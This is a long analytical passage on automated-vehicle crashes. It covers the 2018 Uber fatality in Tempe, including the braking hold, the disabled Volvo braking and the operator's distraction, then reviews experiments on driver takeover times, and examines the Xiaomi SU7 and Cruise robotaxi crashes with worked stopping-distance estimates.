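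The Munich system described earlier does little classification, so it would not have depended on these labels. But a system that waits for something to enter the car's path would also have reacted late, since Herzberg was not partly in that path until about 1.5 s before impact. The software had to predict that she would keep walking in order to stop for her comfortably.

### A second without braking

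Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression, and for one second it did not brake. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

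The software did not alert the operator when the hold began, as the NTSB's final report states, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says it did. Uber expected her to recognise the danger by herself.

If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software calculated whether braking within its two limits could avoid the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 s before impact, when the car was less than 4 m from Herzberg.

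Uber told investigators that it had introduced the hold because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The fear was reasonable, since following traffic was a real hazard for these cars. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures do not show how often sudden braking was to blame.

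The one-second hold was meant to deal with that hazard, but at 43 mph it used up 19 of the 22 m the car had left. The rule for what came next is harder to defend, because the car did least in the worst emergencies. It would brake as hard as allowed if 6.9 m/s² was enough to avoid a collision, but if avoiding it took 7.1 m/s², the car would do nothing for a second and then slow gently. This rule makes sense only if the operator is almost certain to act, or if hitting someone at 18 mph does as much harm as hitting them at 39 mph.

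### What harder braking would have done

The speeds in the log make it possible to estimate what the car could have done in those last 22 m. The starting speed is 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. If the car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed at impact is

v = √(19.3² − 2ad).

With a = 7 m/s² and d = 22 m, v is about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. Of the figures below, the NTSB published only the actual impact speed. The others are simple estimates that ignore any delay in the brakes.

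| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³, the limit at the time | About 35 mph |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s², the limits after the crash | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the most the car could manage on that road | Stops with little more than a metre to spare |

At 18 mph the car would have had about a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph. Under the jerk limit, though, it could not have braked at anything like that rate in time. Deceleration that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 s left. Removing the one-second hold and changing nothing else would therefore have taken about 4 mph off the impact. (The car was already slowing slightly for its turn. If the extra braking had built up from there, the impact would have been at about 30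 mph.)

The last row of the table casts doubt on the word "unavoidable". Stopping in 22 m takes about 8.4 m/s². That gives a brake threat number of 0.93, just below 1, based on the 9 m/s² that the tyres and road could provide, but 1.2 based on the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. The car would probably have hit her anyway, because real brakes take a few tenths of a second to take effect, but Uber's limit had ruled out even trying to stop in time.

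The software's delay in predicting Herzberg's path mattered more than either braking limit. By 2.2 s before impact, the sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds. If the software had predicted her path then, one second sooner than it did, it would have had just enough time to stop the car without exceeding 7 m/s² of deceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk. That would not have counted as an emergency, so the software would not have held back the brakes.

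### The Volvo's own brakes

Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because Uber's radars worked on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each set might misread the other's signals, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

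Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system issued a warning 2.5 s before impact and began braking 1.4 s before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulated system braked only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from what the two systems did next. Even without automatic braking, if Vasquez had heard the warning and braked fully 1.5 s later, the car would have slowed to about 12 mph by the time it hit Herzberg.

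These simulations probably overstate how well Volvo's system would have performed, because the company ran them itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time, and could slow the car by no more than 28 mph. A car at 43 mph would therefore still be travelling at 15 mph or more, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated impacts below 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the standard car might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

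Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with both Volvo systems active. It had overcome the two obstacles to using them by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking command should prevail. Uber also changed its own software. It removed the hold on braking, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, a later version of the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began braking about half a second later.

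The company reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where false alarms would also have been less dangerous. The result is weak evidence about whether the car needed the hold at 45 mph.

### What an attentive operator could have done

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that they could see much further than the dashboard video suggests. The video seems to support her account because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, but the camera recorded poorly in the dark. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood there in dark clothes with a bicycle, and could see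 her from 637 feet (194 m). The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, which made the colleague easier to spot.

The NTSB used a much shorter distance. The road bends before the crash site, and drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane. The car came out of the bend 3.9 s before impact, 243 feet (74 m) from the point where it hit Herzberg, just as she entered the lane to its left. At 20 m/s it needed 22 m to stop with full braking, so the time budget was

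T = (74 − 22) / 20 = 2.6 s.

A driver who took 1.5 s to react would have stopped with more than 20 m to spare. The NTSB put the time available to react at 1.9 s. It seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 s of braking from the time to impact, which is cautious, because a car braking to a halt travels only half as far as it would at full speed in the same time. An attentive person who noticed Herzberg when the radar detected her would have had about four seconds to react.

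All these figures are for drivers, but a supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake, and this car did not indicate whether it would. A reaction time of 1.5 s leaves 1.1 s of the 2.6 s for that judgement. Experiments on people taking back control show how quickly uncertainty can use up such a margin. Still, the rules required Vasquez not to wait for the car, and a pedestrian walking towards its lane was reason enough to brake.

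### Where she was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's gaze. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 s, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final glance down began 6 s before impact and ended 1 s before it. She started to turn the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 s after.

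The operator's account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet through which operators reported events to Uber. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. In court five years later, her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on the work phone, which was on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

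The records establish that the show was playing and that she was looking down, but no camera filmed the screen, so they do not establish that she was watching it. The NTSB still concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. This is the most likely interpretation, because her explanations changed and the direction of her gaze was consistent with looking at a slot below the tablet where a phone could stand. The defence's version would make her conduct less frivolous, but she still would not have been watching the road.

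An event earlier in the trip suggests how much difference an alert can make. About 19 minutes before the crash, when the show was already playing, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later.

### One operator, seldom checked

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded events on a laptop. That autumn the company replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had started in the laptop job and began training to work alone on 25 October.

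Moving from two operators to one took away a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to phone use. The remaining operator, who was responsible for watching the road, sometimes had to look away to tap the tablet. Uber could have made up for some of this by checking the video from inside its cars, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely did so, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

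Vasquez knew the rule. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine feature about her, describes a poster in Uber's garage of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". But a poster does little to prevent automation complacency, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also attributed automation complacency to the company, which had removed the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

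The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's light supervision of testing. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's committee for overseeing self-driving cars met only twice.

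After the crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each car. It installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also set up its first safety department.

### The prosecution

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which had quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was convicted of an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

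NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in the operator's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. It classes the car as Level 3. If that were right, she would have had a strong defence, because a Level 3 system alerts the driver when they need to take over, and this one gave its alert 0.2 s before impact. But the NTSB describes the software as an attempt at Level 4, still under test, and Uber had told its operators to watch the road at all times, so her duty began before the alert.

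### The moral crumple zone

People in this position can become what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little real control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside.

Whether Vasquez fits depends first on how much control she had. By the time of the alert she had none. But 3.9 seconds before impact she had a clear view, working brakes and enough time to stop, and she did not brake because she was looking down. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention does not explain her inattention on this trip, because the show began about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

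Marc Green, a human factors specialist, thinks this kind of reasoning is too hard on Vasquez. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB traced the crash to a loss of vigilance that was inevitable after so many routine laps, then inexplicably named her as the probable cause. In his view, the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind. Another page on his website, Visual Expert, criticises the police reconstruction for ignoring how much worse people perform when they supervise a car than when they drive it.

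Green is right that months of uneventful laps wear down attention and that Uber should have planned for it. But "inevitable" goes too far, because the operator chose to start a show before setting off, which is different from her mind wandering. It would help to know how many of Uber's other operators did the same. Uber caught 18, which suggests that she was not alone, but it checked so seldom that the true number could be far higher.

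The distribution of blame fits Elish's idea better. Uber chose the labels its software gave to objects, the hold on braking, the lack of a warning during that hold, and the number of people in the car. It also chose to run without Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Vasquez controlled none of these, yet she alone faced criminal charges. The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not settle who deserved charges, because by law the board does not assign blame.

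Vasquez's phone use makes her more blameworthy, but it did not make Uber's arrangement more dangerous. A conscientious operator could have been looking down at the tablet from four seconds before impact until two seconds before, reporting an event as Uber asked. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and full braking, that operator would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph. The term "moral crumple zone" would describe that operator's position almost exactly, but it describes Vasquez's only in part, because she had given up most of her chance to prevent the crash before the software failed.

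## Experiments on how long drivers need to take back control

The 1.5 s reaction time used so far is reasonable for someone who is already driving. A person whose car has been driving itself may first have to put down a phone, find the pedals and work out what is happening. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to measure how long this takes.

Most takeover experiments follow the same plan. A volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a video or does a memory task while software drives the simulated car along a motorway. The simulator then issues a takeover request, often because crashed vehicles are blocking the lane, and records how long the driver takes to act.

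### What counts as taking over

Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count the first touch, when the driver puts a hand on the wheel or presses a button. Others count the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses the deliberate input because the first touch is largely a reflex. Drivers take about the same time to make the first touch in easy and difficult situations, so that time reveals little about how hard they find the takeover.

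Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene or chosen well. Measured by takeover time alone, a driver who jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane after 1.2 s does better than one who checks the mirror and changes lane smoothly after 4 s.

### Hurried and unhurried takeovers

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency takeovers, such as the handover before a car leaves the motorway. In a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), 26 drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper. Requests to take control came at random intervals of 30 to 45 s. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to respond and take control. Those reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

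Drivers take back control much faster in emergencies. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another, where drivers only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, the average was 0.87 s.

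Part of this spread is because drivers use the time they are given. Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, quoted by Zhang's group, found that drivers with 3 s to respond took 1.14 s on average, while drivers with 7 s took 3.04 s. When they have time, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. The driver who took 25.7 s could probably have acted much sooner in an emergency, and the mean of 2.72 s partly reflects how urgent the experimenters made their scenarios.

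Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
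| Some request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies. Holding a device delays takeover much more than looking at one, probably because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Age had no clear effect, although older people react more slowly. Zhang's group suggest that older drivers compensate by being cautious and taking over promptly even when they could wait.

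### Why the average misleads

A system that allows only the average takeover time will give many drivers too little time to take back control. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, and they are the ones who crash.

One experiment listed by Liang and colleagues can show the size of the problem. Young drivers in medium traffic, with nothing to distract them, took 3.32 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 s. Suppose their times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed reaction times in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. With mean m and standard deviation s, the curve has

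σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2,

and the share of drivers who need longer than a time budget T is

P(late) = 1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here σ is 0.415 and μ is 1.114.

| Time budget | Share of drivers who act too late |
|---|---|
| 3.3 s (the average) | 42% |
| 5 s | 12% |
| 7 s | 2.3% |
| 10 s | 0.2% |

On this curve, only 0.2% of takeovers exceed the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 allows in certain Level 3 cars, but that would mean about 2,000 late responses in a million takeovers. The real share is probably higher, because averages usually leave out participants who never responded, and no experiment with alert volunteers includes a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

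Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The review proposes an adaptive budget equal to the predicted takeover time for this driver in this situation plus a buffer. A driver holding a phone in heavy traffic would then get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

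An adaptive time budget works for a motorway exit or the end of a mapped area, which the car can predict minutes ahead, but not for an obstacle that the sensors detect late or never.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

At Level 2 the driver has to notice such an obstacle unaided. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how well 106 drivers, all Volvo employees, did this in a car that drove almost perfectly. On a test track in Sweden, the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, with a safety driver in the back seat. After 30 minutes the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable dummy car or a bag of rubbish.

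For 76 of the drivers, the test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of these, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told all 76 to supervise the car and warned them that it might not react to objects in the lane. Sixty of them had received classroom training on the car's limits.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the video of these drivers frame by frame. The object first came into view 11 s before the car reached it, disappeared behind the vehicle ahead, and was fully visible again with 2.5 s left, when it was 49 m away. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 70 km/h needs 27 m to stop, so a driver who waited for that second view had 1.1 s to start braking. Moving 2 m sideways takes about 0.9 s, which left 1.6 s to start steering.

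Drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the situation steered a median of 1.1 s before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 s for those with low trust. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, while 21 of the 46 high-trust drivers did. Of those who crashed, a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, around 7.5 s before reaching the object, so late noticing doesn't explain the difference between them. They differed in how long they took to act after noticing. Drivers showed surprise two seconds earlier at the dummy car than at the bag, but did not steer significantly earlier. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act.

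This differs from automation complacency because these drivers were checking at the end. They saw the object and concluded that the car would deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because, unlike the crashes, they depend on drivers' memories. Drivers gave the ratings after the event, and someone who has just driven into a dummy car may explain it by saying that they trusted the automation. Working for the manufacturer may also have raised their trust, although the training should have made them more wary than ordinary owners.

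A driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found the same tendency to wait. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and closer to a collision when supervising a Level 2 system than when driving themselves.

### What improves a takeover

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) casts doubt on how much situation awareness alone helps drivers take back control. Situation awareness means knowing what is around the car and what is likely to happen around it next. In the research the paper brings together, drivers with better situation awareness did not reliably steer more smoothly or keep further from a collision. Mental load and spare capacity (how much attention the driver has left over) mattered more. Some earlier studies had linked awareness to faster takeovers, but they often failed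 to separate reflexes from deliberate inputs.

These findings refine the older results. The Volvo drivers had little to do except watch, so they should have had mental capacity to spare, yet over a quarter crashed. A driver seems to need at least three things: knowledge of the hazard, enough attention to plan a response, and the belief that the car will not respond for them.

A warning could convince drivers that they need to act, as well as alert them to the hazard. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that an alert would have made their drivers act sooner, but they did not test one. In Zhang's data, drivers responded faster to sound and vibration than to a purely visual signal, which a person looking at a phone may miss. Warnings that indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time, though they may still help drivers choose the right response. Zhang's group conclude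 that designers would gain more by preparing drivers to take over than by inventing new alerts.

Drivers also need time to work out what an alert means. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* used a simulator to study a system that malfunctioned on a bend. It concluded that people are generally unsuited to monitoring such a system if they must spot the fault themselves. It recommends a warning before the bend, at least 1.74 s before the driver has to steer, but notes that drivers often ignore warnings. Of the accident analysts it surveyed, 86% expected drivers to need extra reaction time when the cue was a warning message.

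### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire, killing three university students. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver assistance system for motorways. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) notes that this was the base model, which relied on cameras and lacked the lidar of the more expensive versions. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic onto the side normally used by oncoming vehicles.

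Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log, which SHINE, Carscoops and the blog Pandayoo reproduce in part.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistance active at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, turns the wheel 22° left and presses the brake to 31% |
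| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° to the right, brake at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

About a second after the warning, the driver had turned the wheel well past 2 degrees and pressed the brake well past 10%, an excellent takeover by the experiments' definition. The average participant in Zhang's pooled studies took more than twice as long.

The warning still came too late, or nearly so. The impact followed two to four seconds later, and at the speeds in the log the car would have covered 59 to 118 m by then. A driver who travels for one second at 116 km/h and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 106 m to stop. If the impact came three seconds after the takeover, as KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports, full braking could just have stopped the car. If it came after two seconds, full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 56 km/h. If it came after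 one second, braking would have made little difference.

The car lost only 19 km/h, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 m/s². The driver may have braked gently while trying to steer round the barrier, or may not have had time to see how little room there was. The driver died, and the log doesn't show which of these happened. It also doesn't show when someone watching the road could first have seen the barriers, so the time budget may have begun before the warning. The log comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in showing that its system gave a warning and that a person was in control at the end.

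After its warning, the car slowed only gently and left the driver to avoid the barrier. If it had braked fully 0.3 s after the warning, it would have needed about 84 m to stop, which would have been enough if the barrier was three seconds away.

Authorities in Tongling, the nearest city, immediately set up a special team to investigate the Xiaomi SU7 crash, according to Shen in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes an earlier crash in similar circumstances, in China in December 2022. A car with a similar assistance system drove into a construction zone on an urban expressway at 11 p.m. without giving any warning.

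### Do the experiments apply to real roads?

Drivers in a simulator may take longer to respond because they know they cannot get hurt. Nearly all the experiments in Zhang's data used simulators; only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of just 1.14 s from four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles. That supports the concern about simulators, but many of those takeovers were probably by test drivers, who are paid to be ready. In Zhang's data, more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different times. The Volvo experiment used a real car at 70 km/h, though its drivers knew they were in a study and that nobody was inside the dummy. Simulators may therefore overstate how long an attentive driver takes in an emergency. There is less reason to doubt comparisons made in them, such as how much holding a phone delays a takeover.

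Most participants are also new to the system, and owners may do better with practice. Zhang's group found that people were a full second faster the second time. But experiments pack takeovers together to collect enough data, and a second takeover within an hour is very different from an owner's second takeover, which may come months after the first. In a Delft simulator study, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant faced nine requests, all within a minute of the automation starting, so they would have been waiting for the next one.

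Owners are less likely than test participants to expect a takeover request. Visual Expert, citing a 2021 paper by de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, argues that the tests are too short for drivers to become bored or tired, or to build up trust. Long use may also weaken driving skills, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The Volvo result suggests that half an hour without a fault is enough to mislead some people. Months of such driving could plausibly mislead more, but these experiments did not follow anyone for that long. Familiarity with the system probably speeds up frequent, routine takeovers but makes rare emergencies more dangerous.

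The most hopeful response is to have the car monitor the driver. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car issues a reminder when they leave the road for too long. Victor and colleagues report that reminders worked on the behaviour being measured, keeping drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Monitoring might also identify the drivers most at risk, since 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A reminder could well have saved Herzberg in Tempe, where Vasquez looked down for five of the six seconds before the crash.

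Monitoring helps much less when a driver is watching the road but waiting for the car to act. All 21 Volvo crashes happened despite the reminders, and a rule requiring hands on the wheel made no clear difference, as 9 of the 30 drivers under the rule crashed, against 12 of the 46 without it. The rule may help with other failures, such as a car drifting out of its lane, because a driver already holding the wheel can correct the path at once. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists mode confusion and false beliefs about what a system can do among the common problems with Level 2 cars, and a camera pointed at the driver's eyes detects neither. Cars should still have one, because distraction is common and reminders are a small burden, but having a camera is weak grounds for assuming that the driver will catch what the car misses.

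### How far the car travels first

The table converts measured takeover times into the distance a car covers before the driver acts, assuming constant speed. Stopping at 7 m/s² adds 14 m from 50 km/h and 79 m from 120 km/h. The experiments took place at various speeds. In some, drivers had no reason to rush, so the longest distances show how early a routine request must come, not how people respond to an obstacle.

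| Measured time | At 50 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s: Xiaomi driver, approximate | 14 m | 33 m |
| 1.14 s: average in real vehicles (Liang and colleagues) | 16 m | 38 m |
| 1.9 s: fastest unhurried takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 26 m | 63 m |
| 2.72 s: mean of 520 averages (Zhang and colleagues) | 38 m | 91 m |
| 4.33 s: average for older drivers who were reading, low urgency (Liang and colleagues) | 60 m | 144 m |
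| 19.79 s: longest average, with a 60 s countdown (Zhang and colleagues) | 275 m | 660 m |
| 25.7 s: slowest unhurried takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 357 m | 857 m |

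## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved when it should have stayed still

The Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had nobody aboard to take over, and the only people who could correct it were in an office in Arizona. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

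Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) blacked out much of Exponent's report before filing both with California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school centre, says Exponent is known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reads the same evidence more critically in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merges the reports' separate timelines.

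### Two collisions

At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

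| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 6.6 m short of where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
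| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with a rear tyre on her legs |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking the moment she landed in its lane. It requested braking half a second later, after covering about two-thirds of the distance to her.

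The software had an earlier chance to brake, because it had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. It checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 23 m from where it later hit her. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 7 m. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first.

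Koopman also criticises how the car approached the pedestrian. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### How the software chose to move

After a collision, the software had to choose between staying put and pulling over. It first sorted whatever the car had hit into one of two groups, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and the other for people and small objects. Anything it could not classify went into the second group. It then estimated which side of the car had made contact, using the object's tracked position just before impact. It used these and other details to estimate how severe the collision was, and chose a response.

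The robotaxi therefore treated the woman as a possible person, even though it had lost track of her. After the impact, it was wrong about where she was, and its label for her made no difference to what it did. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software predicted the wrong path for Herzberg largely because it mislabeled her.

Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, leaving only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. It rated this as less severe than a frontal impact and selected an "outermost lane stop" (driving to the edge of the road) instead of an emergency stop.

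The public version of the report gives no reason for pulling over after a side impact except to reach a safe state. A likely reason is that an object struck by the side of the car should be beside it, leaving the road ahead clear. That assumption is poor when the car hits a person, who can fall under the wheels.

Even after this error, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and the car drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even though it had recorded the wrong kind of impact.

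### Evidence of a person under the car

The car's sensors recorded several signs that she was underneath:

- A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.
- The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her.
- A wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement.
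- The software had tracked her for more than half a minute before losing her a few feet away, around the time the Nissan hit her.

Some of these signs can have ordinary causes. Anti-lock brakes activate during hard braking, and wheels spin on slippery roads. Together they were strong evidence that someone was under the car, but the software did not combine them. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

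The car eventually stopped only because its software mistook the spinning wheel for a malfunction. The wheel sensors disagreed about how far each wheel had turned, so the software put the car into a "degraded state", a mode for driving with a malfunction, though Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car then made what Exponent calls an immediate stop, which took three seconds. It could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over, so the software's mistake may have spared the pedestrian another 80 feet of dragging.

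### The choice inside the minimal risk condition

California's rules for automated vehicles define a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to automatically when the automated driving system fails or when a human driver fails to respond to a request to take over. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. SAE International's definition refers only to a reduced risk of a crash.

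The vehicle still has to choose where to stop, which is itself a stop-or-go decision. When a car malfunctioned, Cruise based this choice on how well the car could still drive. A car with a moderate fault would pull over somewhere safe. With a more serious fault, it would slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as junctions. If it had lost its main driving functions altogether, it would stop quickly in its lane.

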